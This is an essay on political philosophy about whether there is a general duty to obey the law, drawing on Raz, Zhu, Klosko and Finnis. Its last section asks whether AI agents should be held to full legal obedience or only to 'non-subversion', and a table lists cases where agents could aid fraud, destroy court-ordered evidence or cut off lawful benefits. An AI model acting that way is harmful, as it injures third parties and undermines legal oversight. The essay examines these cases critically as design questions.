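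Dagger has a different complaint about theories that replace a duty with a liability. He thinks they only postpone the hard question, because their defenders still have to show why anyone is subject to the power. Simmons could likewise ask Zhu why a legislature that the driver never agreed to may take away her claim not to be fined. Zhu says that she is liable only to her own state's power, which describes her tie to that state but doesn't explain it. He admits that an anarchist can still deny that any existing state has the rights on his list, and claims only that the anarchist now needs a new argument, since it is no longer enough to show that people have no general duty to obey. That is fair, but the new argument may not be hard to find. If the driver's lack of consent prevents the legislature from giving her duties, it is natural to think that it also prevents the legislature from taking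 away her claims.

Some defenders of the duty to obey also object that civil disobedience becomes trivial if everyone is at liberty to break the law. Zhu concedes that his view makes civil disobedience easier to justify. But the woman who serves soup in the park differs from the driver because she breaks the law openly, for reasons of conscience and to change it. She may also choose to accept her punishment, though on his view she has no duty to.

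### Raz on authority and imposed duties

Raz defends the same link between a right to rule and a duty to obey, but he argues from the nature of authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* he argues that the appeal for compliance, which distinguishes authority from locking people up, makes sense only because it invokes a duty to obey. A robber also wants compliance but gets it by making a threat, whereas a judge tells people what they are bound to do.

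Zhu denies that a state with a right to rule must invoke a duty to obey. A state demands obedience, but it less obviously claims that people have a *moral* duty to do whatever the law commands. Zhu cites the legal philosophers Matthew Kramer, Kenneth Himma and Philip Soper, who deny that legal systems necessarily or typically make this claim. If they are right, a traffic code can legally require a driver to stop without claiming that she has a moral duty to do so. Raz would probably say that no judge thinks of her own orders in this way. He may be right about judges, but that would show at most that they believe in a duty to obey.

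Raz's other argument is more ambitious. He says, in a sentence quoted in Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority*, that by exercising authority "we impose on others duties they did not have before". Many official acts, such as granting licences, appointing ambassadors and dissolving marriages, don't seem to impose duties. Raz answers that the effects of all such acts ultimately depend on imposing duties, sometimes very indirectly, and that the duties may come from the authority or from somebody else. A fishing licence, for instance, would be worth nothing if people without one were equally free to fish.

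This is persuasive, but partly because Hohfeld defines claims and liberties in terms of duties, so anyone who changes a person's claims or liberties also changes somebody's duties. When the judge sentences the driver, the driver loses her claim to the money, so the clerk no longer has a duty to leave it alone. We can describe the whole effect in terms of duties without giving the driver a duty. Zhu quotes Raz's own formula, that normative powers are abilities "to impose or revoke duties", and the power Zhu describes revokes duties that officials owed to the driver.

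To get from there to the strong legitimacy thesis, Raz needs to show that some of the duties fall on the state's subjects and require them to do what the law says. Zhu finds no argument for this. He suggests that the effects of authority might lead back to the duty to accept the state's monopoly instead. This reply is weaker, because by his own account the state doesn't create that duty by exercising authority.

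### Traffic and defence

The strong legitimacy thesis also has a practical defence. A state that can't keep traffic moving or protect people from invasion is hardly worth having, and it would be odd to call it legitimate. So if a state can provide these goods only when its subjects have a duty to obey, or at least think they have one, it can't be legitimate otherwise. Zhu finds one version of this argument in Raz and another in Klosko.

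Raz's version is about coordination. Drivers all want to use the same side of the road, and few mind much which side it is. If there is no custom to follow, an authority can choose a side. Raz thinks this solves the problem only if the choice gives people a new reason to act by placing them under an obligation. But Zhu points out that, on Raz's own description, each driver needs only a reason to believe that most of the others will choose a particular side. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in September 1967, a driver who thought she owed the government nothing still had an excellent reason to change sides.

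Raz could ask why people look to the state for such decisions if it didn't begin by imposing duties on them. Zhu gives two possible explanations. The first, from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, is that good lawmaking procedures often produce the right answer to moral questions that have only one. People get used to consulting the law, and then expect others to consult it on matters where any of several answers would do. The second is that everyone knows the state can punish people who don't follow its decisions. Either could explain why drivers expect one another to follow the traffic code. Raz himself says that ten years into a successful scheme against river pollution, people's reason to keep to it is the actual practice and not the law, and the same seems true of driving on the right.

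Defence is a harder case because an army protects everyone in the country, including those who haven't paid for it, so people have a reason not to contribute. Klosko imagines a citizen called Grey who would rather not contribute and whose refusal would have no detectable effect on anyone. If Grey has no duty to obey, the state must explain to him why he should pay, and Klosko thinks it will find this difficult. Even if Grey admits that he ought to help defend his country, the state must still explain why he has to pay taxes or serve in the army instead of helping in some way he prefers. If there are many people like Grey, the country will have no defence. If Grey does have a duty to obey, he must justify not contributing, and he usually won't have a good enough excuse.

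The best part of this argument is its point about the form of Grey's contribution. Fairness may require him to do his share, but it can't determine that he should pay a fifth of his income by the end of April. Somebody has to decide the amount and the deadline, and the decision is useless if each citizen replaces it with his own.

Zhu replies that the state doesn't have to persuade Grey. It has a liberty to enforce the tax, so he has to consider the penalty as well as his conscience, and either may lead him to pay. Klosko himself accepts that people without a duty to obey can have other moral reasons to comply, so he can't assume that they will think only of saving money. Zhu's reply seems right about wages, which employers report. It is less clearly right about cash that a plumber takes at the door, since the tax office will probably never learn of it. But many plumbers presumably leave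 some of that cash undeclared now, and their countries still collect enough tax to fund an army.

The claim that the state needs its subjects to *have* a duty is also odd. If Grey has never heard of his duty, it won't lead him to pay tax, but believing that he has one might. Zhu allows for this by including subjects who merely presuppose the duty, and he says that anyone who accepts the argument's main premise will find its conclusion very hard to resist. That is too generous to the argument. If the state needs only Grey's belief, it can be legitimate and well defended even though he is mistaken. It would be uncomfortable for a government to depend on this mistake, especially if officials knew about it and encouraged it, but Grey still wouldn't have a duty to obey.

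### Threats, contracts and spending

Raz's account of how much a government could do without any authority is a good test of the practical argument. He first imagines that the law forbids only things that are wrong anyway, such as murder and the neglect of children. Conscientious people would behave well without this law, but its threat of penalties for others reassures them that nobody will take advantage of them. The people who run this system needn't be under the government's authority either. They could work for a salary, under a contract, and they would treat offenders only in ways that are morally appropriate for people who neglect their duties.

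A government can also do a great deal by spending. Raz wrote in 1985, before many states sold their telephone companies, that in many countries the state was the largest employer and controlled the ports, airports and telephones. It can try to reduce unemployment or help a poor region without commanding anyone. If it wants racial equality in employment, it can give its contracts only to firms that offer equal opportunities.

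Much of the state's work on traffic and defence would continue under such a government. A roundabout makes a driver slow down whether or not she thinks she has a duty to, and a state that pays soldiers well enough may not need to conscript anyone.

But roundabouts and soldiers cost money, and the government can threaten Grey with a penalty if he doesn't pay his taxes. In Raz's example, though, the threats are aimed at people who neglect duties they already have, so threatening Grey is justified in the same way only if he already owes something. Raz does think that a duty to pay tax probably applies equally to all citizens. Even if a government doesn't need its subjects to have a *general* duty to obey, it may therefore still need them to have a few particular duties. The practical argument is much more plausible about taxes than about the red light on the empty road.

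A second difficulty is that if officials don't follow the law, dishonest people have no reason to fear it. Raz answers that officials can be bound by their contracts, but he admits that this might not always be practical. He also admits that an organisation without authority even over its own staff might be less like a government than like a corporation that does good works. But his conclusion doesn't require the state to lack authority over its officials, because he denies only that *everyone* has a duty to obey *all* the laws. A judge can have a duty to apply the traffic code because she agreed to, even if the driver has no duty to stop at the light.

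### Do people believe in a duty to obey?

If a state depends on its subjects believing that they must obey, it matters whether they believe it. Klosko surveyed people's attitudes and reported the results in a 2011 article, "Are Political Obligations Content Independent?" According to the passage Zhu quotes, people strongly believe that they have moral requirements to obey the law, but they generally expect a law to be justified by its content. They regularly disobey laws that lack a clear basis and "make no bones about this". Zhu infers that people don't believe they have a moral duty to obey the law simply because it is the law.

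This finding is awkward for Klosko's own argument about defence. If existing states maintain armies and traffic systems although most of their subjects don't believe in a content-independent duty, then states can manage without that belief. They may still need their subjects to hold some moral belief about the law. The people in his survey thought they were morally required to obey laws that made sense to them, and most people see the sense in a tax that pays for an army. Perhaps Grey pays because he thinks this tax is justified, and would stop if he came to think it wasn't.

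People who cheerfully break pointless laws might still accept a weak prima facie duty to keep them. The driver might say that, strictly speaking, she ought to have stopped, but that it hardly mattered. To distinguish her from someone who sees nothing wrong with driving on, a survey would have to ask whether people think such acts are even slightly wrong, as well as what they do.

To find out whether a sense of duty makes people comply, researchers would have to separate it from other attitudes that usually go with it. Many social scientists, following Weber, treat legitimacy as a kind of support. The psychologist Tom Tyler, whose *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) Simmons quotes, calls legitimacy a "reservoir of loyalty on which leaders can draw." Someone who feels bound to obey probably also trusts the courts and approves of the police. If researchers combine these attitudes into one score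 and find that people with high scores break fewer laws, the sense of duty may have nothing to do with it. A study would also have to account for habit, indoctrination and fear of punishment, which Simmons mentions as other causes of compliance.

Even a perfect study of this kind would not show that people have a moral duty to obey. Simmons argues that a state can't acquire rights over people just by making them feel loyal, since it could then become legitimate by indoctrinating them. People have often felt obligated to rulers whose only claim on them was irresistible power. Subjects who are selfish or deceived may also feel no duty to a state that has a right to their obedience. So Klosko's results don't refute the duty to obey, and different results wouldn't have proved it. For a consent theorist like Simmons, it would matter more if people had freely agreed to obey, but they can feel bound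 to obey without having agreed to.

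## If there is no general duty, what reasons to keep the law remain?

Someone who feels bound to obey the law may have good reason to keep many laws, even if she has no duty that covers all of them. Raz discusses these reasons in his 1985 article. He keeps the link between a right to rule and a duty to obey, so he separates the duty to obey from just government, while Applbaum and Edmundson separate it from legitimacy.

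Luo (2018), in *Political obligation as a moral necessity*, summarises Raz's *service conception* of authority. On this view, a government has authority over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. A government can therefore have authority over one person but not over her neighbour.

### The paradox of the just government

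Most theorists think that people have no duty to obey an unjust state but do have a duty to obey a reasonably just one, and that this duty becomes stricter, or at least clearer, as the state becomes more just. Raz argues that the reverse may be true. A state is just partly because its laws are moral, and a law that requires people to do something is moral only if they morally ought to do it. The reason they ought to do it can't be a duty to obey the law, because we have to know whether the laws are moral before we can say whether there is such a duty. So people in a just state already have moral duties to do what the law requires, and a duty to obey adds nothing to them. A duty to obey would make a difference in an unjust state, but most theorists agree that it doesn't exist there.

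Raz compares a moral duty to obey the law with the *legal* duty to obey it. Everyone has the legal duty, but people hardly ever mention it, because it is only a short way of saying that they have legal duties to pay tax, keep their contracts, not libel anyone, and so on. A moral duty to obey would similarly just summarize other moral duties.

He goes further by distinguishing conforming to a law from obeying it. People *conform* to a law when they do what it requires for any reason, and they *obey* it when they do so because the law requires it. A decent person conforms to the law against murder without obeying it. If refraining from murder out of obedience would be a moral distortion, it is hard to see how people could have a duty to obey that law. So as a law becomes more just, people have more reason to conform to it but less reason to obey it.

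One might answer that obedience is not the worst reason for sparing someone, since it is better than sparing him so that he will die more painfully later. Raz replies in a footnote that this may show only which of two evils is worse, because we usually think that being confused about one's duties is less bad than being cruel.

Raz himself calls the paradox merely apparent, since some laws do create obligations. Luo objects more fundamentally that the argument treats the duty to obey as the sum of separate duties to obey each law, such as those against murder and theft, whereas defenders of the duty argue from the value of the legal system as a whole. On Luo's own view, which draws on Kant, people need a legal system to settle and carry out what they owe one another, so they have to comply with all of it. Such a duty can overlap with others without being perverse. A husband who has vowed to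 be loyal to his wife would have owed her loyalty anyway, and his vow gives him a second reason to be loyal.

The husband's case shows that a duty can be redundant and still be real, but his vow binds him because he made it. The need for a legal system does not explain as well why the driver has to stop at a red light on an empty road, because the system can function whether or not she stops. To find out how far the system's value extends to particular laws, we have to look at what people achieve by keeping them.

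### Safety rules and barbecues

Raz describes three typical situations in which ordinary people do have to obey. In one, he imagines using tools at work that could injure passers-by. The government has issued safety regulations, and the experts who wrote them judge the danger much more reliably than he does, so he has to follow the regulations. Raz thinks many laws are like this, including those on medicines, car maintenance and qualifications for certain jobs.

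This reason depends on who knows more. The greatest expert on pharmaceuticals has no such reason to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. Other people can sometimes spend the time and money to study a problem themselves, or take advice from a friend who understands it. Raz says that in these cases the law is like a knowledgeable friend.

One danger is that people will overestimate what they know. A builder who has used the same saw for twenty years may feel sure that he can do without the guard. But on the service conception, if the experts are in fact more reliable than he is, he has to follow their rules however sure he feels.

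It is less clear whom he wrongs if he doesn't, though the natural answer is the passers-by, whom he already had a duty not to endanger. Raz counts this as authority, but Buchanan's car mechanic also knows best and has no right to rule anyone. Authority that consists only in being more reliable seems to fall well short of the right to rule that states claim.

The second situation involves coordination rather than expertise. Suppose everyone has reason to preserve the countryside, but visitors to a popular beauty spot all have barbecues, and the damage is already so bad that one person giving hers up would achieve nothing. Then the government bans barbecues except in a few places. Because people can now expect others to stop, her restraint may do some good, and Raz thinks she has an obligation to obey the ban. He puts most taxes and most environmental standards in the same category.

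Her reason to obey the barbecue ban depends on what other people do. If they all ignore it, giving up her barbecue is as pointless as it was before the ban. This argument can't extend to the law as a whole, because murder is wrong however many other people commit it.

It doesn't even cover everything in the ban. Lawmakers have to simplify, because they need rules that many people can understand and that officials can enforce without corruption or harassment. Someone who understands the purpose of the ban may see that she should do more than it requires, such as not lighting a fire in a permitted place during a drought. She may also find that part of the ban has no purpose where she is, in which case Raz thinks she has no reason to follow that part. The same is true of the driver if the road really is empty.

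This argument is weakest where it claims that her restraint does some good. If the grass will recover as long as most visitors hold back, one barbecue may do no harm even after the ban has succeeded, just as Klosko's Grey could keep his money without weakening the army. To explain why she still shouldn't light it, we probably have to appeal to fairness, because she would enjoy the meadow while others gave up their barbecues to restore it. Raz can't easily say this, because he holds that an act can't be unfair if it neither harms anyone nor hinders a public good. Luo replies that we blame passengers who don't buy tickets on public transport for acting unfairly, even though they may not harm anyone in particular.

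This seems right about the passengers, but it doesn't follow that the driver is unfair too. There would be no trains if nobody bought a ticket, whereas nobody would lose anything if everyone drove through red lights when the road really was empty. Other drivers do wait at such lights, but their waiting doesn't produce a benefit that she enjoys at their expense. Raz should give up the claim that harmless acts are never unfair, but he can keep his view of the empty road.

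### Why not block the road to a power plant?

In the remaining case, the person who has to obey thinks the government is wrong. Raz supposes that he disagrees with its decision to allow nuclear power plants. He could illegally block the roads to a construction site to keep out building materials. If this had any success, it would encourage other people to break the law whenever they thought they could force the government to change its policies, which would make it harder for the government to do its job. Raz still considers the government fairly just, so he has an obligation not to block the roads.

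He has to keep the law only because breaking it would make the government less able to do good. This obligation doesn't depend on the government knowing best about nuclear power, or on its organising something he has reason to join. The government has no authority over him on this question. The law still matters, because blocking the roads would not have undermined the government in this way if it had been legal.

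A reason that doesn't depend on authority can apply to people who aren't subject to the government. Raz points out that a foreign state may hold back to avoid undermining his government's ability to do useful things. Suppose the power plant is close to a border and the neighbouring country objects to it. That country may protest or refuse to buy the electricity. But if it secretly paid people to block the roads, it would undermine a decent government in much the same way as the people it paid. Disobedience wouldn't explain why this was wrong, since the neighbouring country isn't subject to that government.

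The blockade therefore shows that a person can have an obligation to keep a law, and to keep it partly because it is the law, without accepting that its makers have a right to rule her. Arguments about obedience often conflate the obligation with that acceptance. Raz agrees here with Wolff, who held that one can have reason to do as a self-proclaimed authority says without submitting to it.

Edmundson's duty not to interfere with officials has a similar purpose, but Raz's reason depends much more on effects. If nobody detects the driver's forged document, the court can work as well as before. Raz says that undetected offences generally don't make a government less effective, and neither do many breaches of contract, which affect only one private person. So he would have to condemn the forgery mainly as dishonesty. His reason does apply to the town where half the drivers ignore red lights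 and then stop politely for the police. None of them obstructs an officer, but each encourages the others, and together they make the town harder to govern.

The effects also depend on who breaks the law. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape execution. He imagines the laws of Athens asking whether a city can survive if private individuals nullify its courts' verdicts. Luo reads Raz as answering that few people could set as bad an example as Socrates. A famous person may therefore have to keep a law that an obscure person is free to break. Most people already judge a police chief who parks on the pavement more strictly than an ordinary driver, although such a difference sounds unfair to the famous.

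Raz's judgement about the blockade is partly a prediction, and it could be wrong. Stable democracies have survived many blockades by farmers and lorry drivers. The obligation is also only prima facie, so a sufficiently bad policy could justify blocking the road. It applies less clearly to the woman who serves soup in the park, because she is trying to persuade the council, whereas Raz is concerned with people who try to force a government to change its policies.

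Expertise and coordination explain why people should keep many laws, and defenders of a general duty sometimes use this argument to cover the rest, saying that breaking any of them would weaken the government. Raz replies that many offences do not weaken it. For example, the driver on the empty road can see as well as any traffic engineer that nobody is coming, she has nobody to coordinate with, and nobody will copy her. Beyond a small core of duties that everyone shares, such as paying tax and avoiding political terrorism, how much of the law a person has to obey depends on what she knows and on her circumstances.

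Luo doubts that people can support a government without generally obeying it. If a government has authority because people do better by following its directives, then following them seems to be the proper way to support it. This would be a good argument if everyone did better by following every directive, but an expert on pharmaceuticals doesn't do better by following the drug regulations. She can still support the government by paying her taxes and not bribing its judges.

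### Finnis and the seamless web

Raz leaves each person to work out which laws she has reason to keep. In *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, Finnis (1985) thinks this misunderstands what law is for. He belongs to the natural law tradition, which explains law by the human goods it serves. He objects to a remark in *The Authority of Law*, where Raz considers someone deciding whether to join her neighbours in not polluting a river. Raz thinks it makes no moral difference to her whether a law, a propaganda campaign or nothing in particular got the neighbours to stop.

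Finnis imagines a farmer who honestly thinks that clean rivers aren't worth the cost. Other ways of disposing of waste are expensive, and his foreign competitors don't have to pay for them. If campaigners ask him to stop polluting, he has no sufficient reason to agree, even if more and more of his neighbours do. But once the legislature bans pollution, he can reason that he should accept the law's burdens because he accepts its benefits. The law protects his farm from damage, makes his customers pay him, and taxes other people to support the price of his crops. He also expects the losers to comply when his own side wins a vote. The campaigners can't appeal to any of this, because their campaign doesn't provide the benefits that the law does.

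This is why Finnis calls the law a seamless web. It links a burden in one part of the farmer's life to benefits in many others, and its subjects may not choose which laws to obey.

He also argues that people need such a web because they disagree even when they mean well. Some want a pure river, some want to use it as a free sewer, some want polluters to pay a fee, and others would allow a little pollution as long as some of the fish survive. If a quarter of the population favours each scheme and acts accordingly, none of the schemes will bring much benefit. Since people won't agree about the river, nearly all of them have to accept the procedure that selects a scheme, even if they think it selected the wrong one.

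Raz agrees that the law presents itself in this way but denies that this settles what people may do. A distinction from his earlier work clarifies his reply. Gavison explains in *Natural Law, Positivism, and the Limits of Jurisprudence* that someone can state what a person's duties are from a legal point of view without endorsing that point of view, as an anarchist lawyer does when he tells a client what the law requires. From the legal point of view, the farmer may not pick and choose. But to conclude that he morally may not, Finnis would have to assume that the farmer has a duty to obey, which is what Finnis was supposed to prove.

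Raz has another reply to the suggestion that a duty to obey would protect the river from farmers who wrongly think they may pollute it. The duty would help only if the farmers weren't also mistaken about having it, and if the legislature wasn't mistaken about the river. A general duty would also require people to follow the legislature on every other subject. Raz says they might gain a clean river but lose as much through the maltreatment of pensioners or people with mental illnesses.

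Finnis is more convincing about the farmer himself. Raz's remark that the law doesn't matter is too strong, and he more or less concedes this with the barbecue case, since the ban gives visitors a reason they didn't have before. Fairness also explains why a man who wins some votes should accept it when he loses one. But this farmer does some damage that other people bear burdens to prevent. Suppose the law forbids farmers to empty waste into ditches because most ditches lead to the river, but this farmer's ditch ends in a sealed pond on his own land. If he uses it, he takes nothing from those who keep the river clean. Finnis argues well that people may not reject laws just because they dislike the burdens, but it doesn't follow that they have to accept a burden that does nobody any good.

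Gavison reviewed books by Raz and Finnis in 1982, before this exchange, and argued that they use different terms but reach similar conclusions about obeying the law. In practice they are certainly close. Raz would tell most farmers to stop polluting, and Finnis could accept that other reasons sometimes outweigh the obligation to obey. But they still disagree about the driver, who on Finnis's view has done at least a small wrong.

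### Respect for law

The reasons in Raz's three cases apply to some laws but not others. Raz thinks someone can also have an obligation to obey the law as a whole, but only if she acquires it in a way she could have avoided. Consent would be enough if the government is reasonably just, but few people have consented. Raz did something like it only once, when he took an oath during his national service. He would have faced a court martial for refusing, and he doesn't think the oath bound him.

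But people can take on obligations without a single act such as a promise. Nobody has to form or continue a friendship, and friends don't agree at some particular moment to be loyal. They still owe each other loyalty, because it is part of what makes them friends. Loyalty requires different things in different relationships, such as not having sex with anyone else or not making disagreements public. Raz calls these obligations *semi-voluntary*, because the relationship itself is optional.

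Raz thinks a person can come to belong to a community in much the same way. The government and the law are the community's official organs. If they represent it justly and accurately, someone who identifies with the community will naturally show this in her attitude to its law. Raz calls this attitude *respect for law*. It includes the belief that she has an obligation to obey because the law is her own and her country's. She feels she betrays the community if she breaks the law for gain, for convenience or through thoughtlessness, even if she harms nobody. A person can similarly be disloyal to a friend without harming or even offending him.

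If the driver has this attitude, she has an obligation to stop at the red light even though the junction is empty, which none of the other arguments established. Her neighbour, who is just as decent but doesn't identify with the country, may drive through.

*The Authority of Law* has a chapter on the subject, also called "Respect for Law". Luo explains that Raz treats respect there as an *expressive reason*, a reason to do what fits a relationship or attitude. Friendship, for example, is an expressive reason to visit a friend in hospital. People express respect for law by obeying it, by respecting the institutions and symbols connected with it, and by not questioning it on every occasion. Raz insists that the obligation to obey comes from the respect. If people respected the law only because they thought everyone already had a duty to obey it, their respect would be unjustified, since there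 is no such duty. So respect has to be defensible for its own sake.

Whether respect for law is defensible depends on the community. People who respect the law express confidence that it is just, and in some countries that confidence is badly misplaced. Luo's examples are Nazi Germany and South Africa under apartheid, where respect for the law would have been morally wrong. According to Raz, it is never wrong to lack respect for law. Some people identify with their village or another community instead of their country, and others identify with their country but have no particular feeling for its legal system.

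Raz regards his view as a return to tradition. The founders of modern political theory, in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, thought that a general obligation to obey had to be voluntary, and he agrees. They also thought that people had generally undertaken one. Raz thinks this is no longer true, because societies have become less homogeneous and less sure of their own identity. Surveys could help to test this claim, since it is about people's attitudes. Klosko's finding that people cheerfully break laws they consider pointless suggests that not many have the obligation that comes with respect for the law, though it can't show whether everyone has a duty to obey.

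### Can an attitude create an obligation?

The respectful driver believes that she has to stop because it is her country's law. According to Raz, she has to stop because she has come to regard the law in this way. But a man who believes that he owes his brother a hundred pounds doesn't come to owe it by believing this, and if the driver read Raz's article, she might conclude that she had been mistaken.

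Friendship suggests a way for the driver to avoid that conclusion. A woman who visits a friend in hospital thinks she should go because he is her friend, not because she feels she should. But he is her friend partly because she cares about him in this way, and if neither of them had such feelings, there would be no friendship to give her a reason. When the driver thinks of the traffic code as *her* law, she may likewise mean that it is the law of a community she identifies with, not just that it applies where she lives. If so, her belief is true. She is mistaken only if she thinks her neighbour has to stop for the same reason.

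But a friendship needs two people. A fan may feel loyal to a singer who has never heard of him, but he isn't her friend, and he doesn't betray her by going to a rival's concert, even if he feels that he does. The driver's fellow citizens may share her attachment to the country, but most of them have never heard of her either. So it seems more plausible that her respect for the law gives her a reason to stop than that it gives anyone else grounds to complain if she doesn't.

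On Raz's account, as Luo describes it, someone has an obligation when she has a reason to act that also excludes reasons against acting, whether or not anyone could complain if she didn't act. A respectful driver can have an obligation in this sense, because she doesn't weigh the minute she would save by breaking the law against her loyalty to the community, just as a good friend doesn't weigh the bus fare against a hospital visit. But this obligation binds only people who happen to feel attached to the community, so it is very different from the one that is supposed to correspond to a state's right to rule.

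People can't usually drop an attachment at will, so an optional bond leaves less to feeling than it might seem. Someone who ends a friendship on the morning he promised to help his friend move house has already been disloyal. A businessman who stopped loving his country when his tax bill arrived would still have a duty to pay, because that duty doesn't depend on his respect for law. Neither does anyone's duty not to assault people. On Raz's view, respect makes the difference mainly when there are no other reasons to obey, as on the empty road, and not much is at stake in those cases.

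### Does anyone have to respect the law?

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that membership in a political community, like family and friendship, creates obligations by itself. He accepted that most people are born into their community and have some choice about leaving it. Luo asks why such a partly voluntary obligation shouldn't be enough for a duty to obey. Luo takes Raz to hold that an obligation isn't genuine unless people were obliged to take on whatever produces it, and offers a counterexample in which a reckless driver knocks someone down and flees. A passer-by then has to call an ambulance, although he never committed himself to anything.

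This misreads Raz, who doesn't deny that friends have genuine obligations to each other. He says only that these obligations aren't general, because people who haven't formed the relationship don't have them. The comparison with families is more of a problem for him. A son who feels nothing for his elderly mother may still owe her some care, and people are usually born into their country, as into their family. Raz mentions families but bases his account on friendship. He could say that the son owes his mother care because she brought him up. If the driver owes her country obedience for a similar reason, her obligation comes from gratitude or fairness, and it is hard to see how running a red light when nobody is there would be ungrateful or unfair.

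Khokhar (2025), in *Political Obligation and Political Recognition*, argues that citizens of a just liberal state have to respect its law. He imagines a society of what the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called "bad men", who see the law only as a prediction of what will happen to them and comply only to avoid punishment. Enforcement is perfect, so nobody breaks a just law. Khokhar thinks something important is still missing, and suggests that it is respect for the law. Since everyone already complies, respect can't be valuable only because it makes people comply.

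Khokhar then argues that citizens have an obligation to recognise one another as free and equal members of their community and to communicate this recognition. Communicating it helps to motivate people to treat one another justly and supports their self-respect. It also matters in itself, since people care about being regarded as equals even when their material goods don't depend on it. But most citizens lead fairly private lives and can't convey anything to millions of strangers, and a daily message on social media would hardly be enough. Khokhar thinks that under certain conditions respect for law is a crucially important way to communicate this recognition, so citizens have to respect the law and therefore have to obey it.

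But the society of bad men lacks more than respect for law. Its members don't care about one another at all, and refrain from violence only because they fear the police. People in another town might ignore red lights on empty roads, but would never hurt a neighbour and gladly pay the taxes that keep the hospital open. That town seems to lack much less, if anything. So the society of bad men may show only that people should care about one another.

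Khokhar can answer that strangers need a way to see that others regard them as equals, and that keeping shared laws provides one. This is plausible for laws that people keep in public. Nobody sees the driver at the empty light, so driving on could count against her only if recognizing others as equals matters even when she doesn't communicate it. But if she would have braked for anyone who appeared, it is hard to see how she fails to regard others as equals by driving on.

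Raz can also accept that Khokhar's bad men lack something valuable without accepting that each of them has a duty to supply it. A world without friendship would be bleak, but nobody has a duty to become friends with the man next door. Similarly, a country may be better because many of its citizens think of its laws as their own, but the driver may do nothing wrong by not sharing that attitude.

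## Should AI be held to obedience or only to non-subversion?

An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal on a computer with little supervision, for instance by sending emails, moving money or filing documents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design such agents to refuse illegal acts even when users order them. But Edmundson and others hold that people owe a legitimate state less than obedience, so developers might also ask less of an agent and design it only for *non-subversion*. Such an agent would not obstruct, corrupt, evade or displace legitimate legal institutions, but the law would not otherwise constrain it.

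Developers can choose whether to hold AI to obedience or only to non-subversion without deciding whether it can have duties, just as a company can fit a lawnmower with a blade guard without thinking that the lawnmower has a duty of care. Accounts of legitimacy are still useful because they describe what institutions need from the people who deal with them, and institutions may need much the same from machines.

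### Three versions of non-subversion

Edmundson, Adams and Zhu developed their views for people. The three design rules below adapt those views to AI and are not published proposals.

- *No obstruction.* The agent doesn't deceive, bribe or hinder an official who is applying the law in good faith. This is Edmundson's duty not to interfere.
- *No disabling.* The agent doesn't stop a legitimate legal institution from functioning. This is based on Adams's right to function, but it covers bribery as well as force.
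- *No displacement.* The agent doesn't make or enforce law in the state's place, or help anyone else to do so. This comes from Zhu's claim that a legitimate state has a right to its monopoly.

An agent that hides one file from a tax inspector obstructs her, but the tax office can still do its work. If an agent instead sends a small court forty thousand truthful complaints in one night, it deceives nobody but stops the court from hearing anyone else. An agent can also displace an institution with everyone's cooperation. Suppose a ministry uses an agent to draft regulations, and its officials gradually stop reading what they sign. Nobody has obstructed the ministry, and it issues more regulations than ever. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on designing AI to operate in accordance with law, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) worry about a circular process in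 which AI systems in effect write the law that governs them, without legitimate authority.

Kolt and colleagues describe AI systems that follow the legal rules that would apply to them if they were human. A fully obedient agent would follow all of those rules, even when no one would notice a breach. O'Keefe and colleagues ask for less. They think that a requirement to obey every law may be too burdensome, and that it is far more important for agents to refrain from murder than from jaywalking.

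### Five cases

The differences are easiest to see in examples:

- A small company's agent submits its annual accounts online. A rule from the age of paper also requires three printed copies, which the registry throws away unopened.
- A man selling his car tells his agent to assure the buyer that the car has never been in an accident, which is false.
- A court orders a firm to hand over its emails, and a manager tells the firm's agent to delete them.
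- An official tells a benefits agency's agent to stop paying people who have criticised the minister, although a statute entitles them to the money.
- A repressive state requires every agent to report users who are planning protests.

The results in the table are inferences from the wording of each rule, not findings from the literature.

| Case | Full obedience | No obstruction | No disabling | No displacement |
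|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated filing rule | Must file the copies | May skip them | May skip them | May skip them |
| Fraud on the buyer | Must refuse | May take part | May take part | May take part |
| Deleting the emails | Must refuse | Must refuse | May delete them | May delete them |
| Official's unlawful instruction | Must refuse | May refuse | May refuse | Must refuse, on a broad reading |
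| Informing on dissidents | Must inform | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

The filing rule is an office version of the red light on the empty road. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) give an even closer example in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. A passenger orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, pointing out that the street is empty and there are no police or cameras. The taxi refuses because the turn would still break the law. But they would let the passenger override the refusal, provided he understands that the taxi will violate a norm and accepts liability for it. They also think a machine should always give reasons for refusing, and that when it refuses to break a norm, it should explain what the norm is for.

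This suggests that the agent could reasonably tell the company's director about the rule on the three printed copies and what they were once for, then skip them if she takes responsibility. The director would then be deciding whether to follow the rule, as the driver does at the light.

The same procedure fails in the fraud case. The seller may accept liability, but that won't help the buyer if the seller has spent the money. Slavkovik and colleagues don't let users override a refusal that protects other people's safety, because those people, such as nearby workers, can't consent to the risk. That reason seems to cover the buyer too, since he hasn't consented to losing his money. But they list illegality among the grounds for refusal that a user may override.

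None of the three versions of non-subversion protects the buyer, because selling him a damaged car doesn't obstruct an official, disable a court or replace the legislature. Edmundson can easily answer that human sellers already have a duty not to cheat people, whatever they owe the state, and that he never meant non-subversion to be anyone's only constraint. But a developer can't assume that an agent will respect other moral duties, so non-subversion alone is a much worse rule for an agent than for a person.

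When the manager orders the agent to delete the emails, full obedience to the law and the rule against obstruction both forbid deleting them. The rule against disabling institutions is too weak to forbid it, since a court can function well without one firm's emails.

Non-subversion is part of following the law, as well as an easier substitute for it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider an agent that decides whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule. They would not want it to take into account that it could bribe the judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to issue a pardon. These could change the outcome of a case but not whether the act was legal. So even a law-following agent needs a rule against obstruction, or it could make its predictions come true by corrupting the court.

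### When the order comes from an official

The benefits official is the hardest of the five cases for anyone who wants to rely on non-subversion. Non-subversion permits the agent to refuse him, because he isn't applying the law in good faith and a refusal wouldn't obstruct the law's administration. But it doesn't require the agent to refuse, so an agent that does whatever its operator wants, short of obstruction, will stop the payments.

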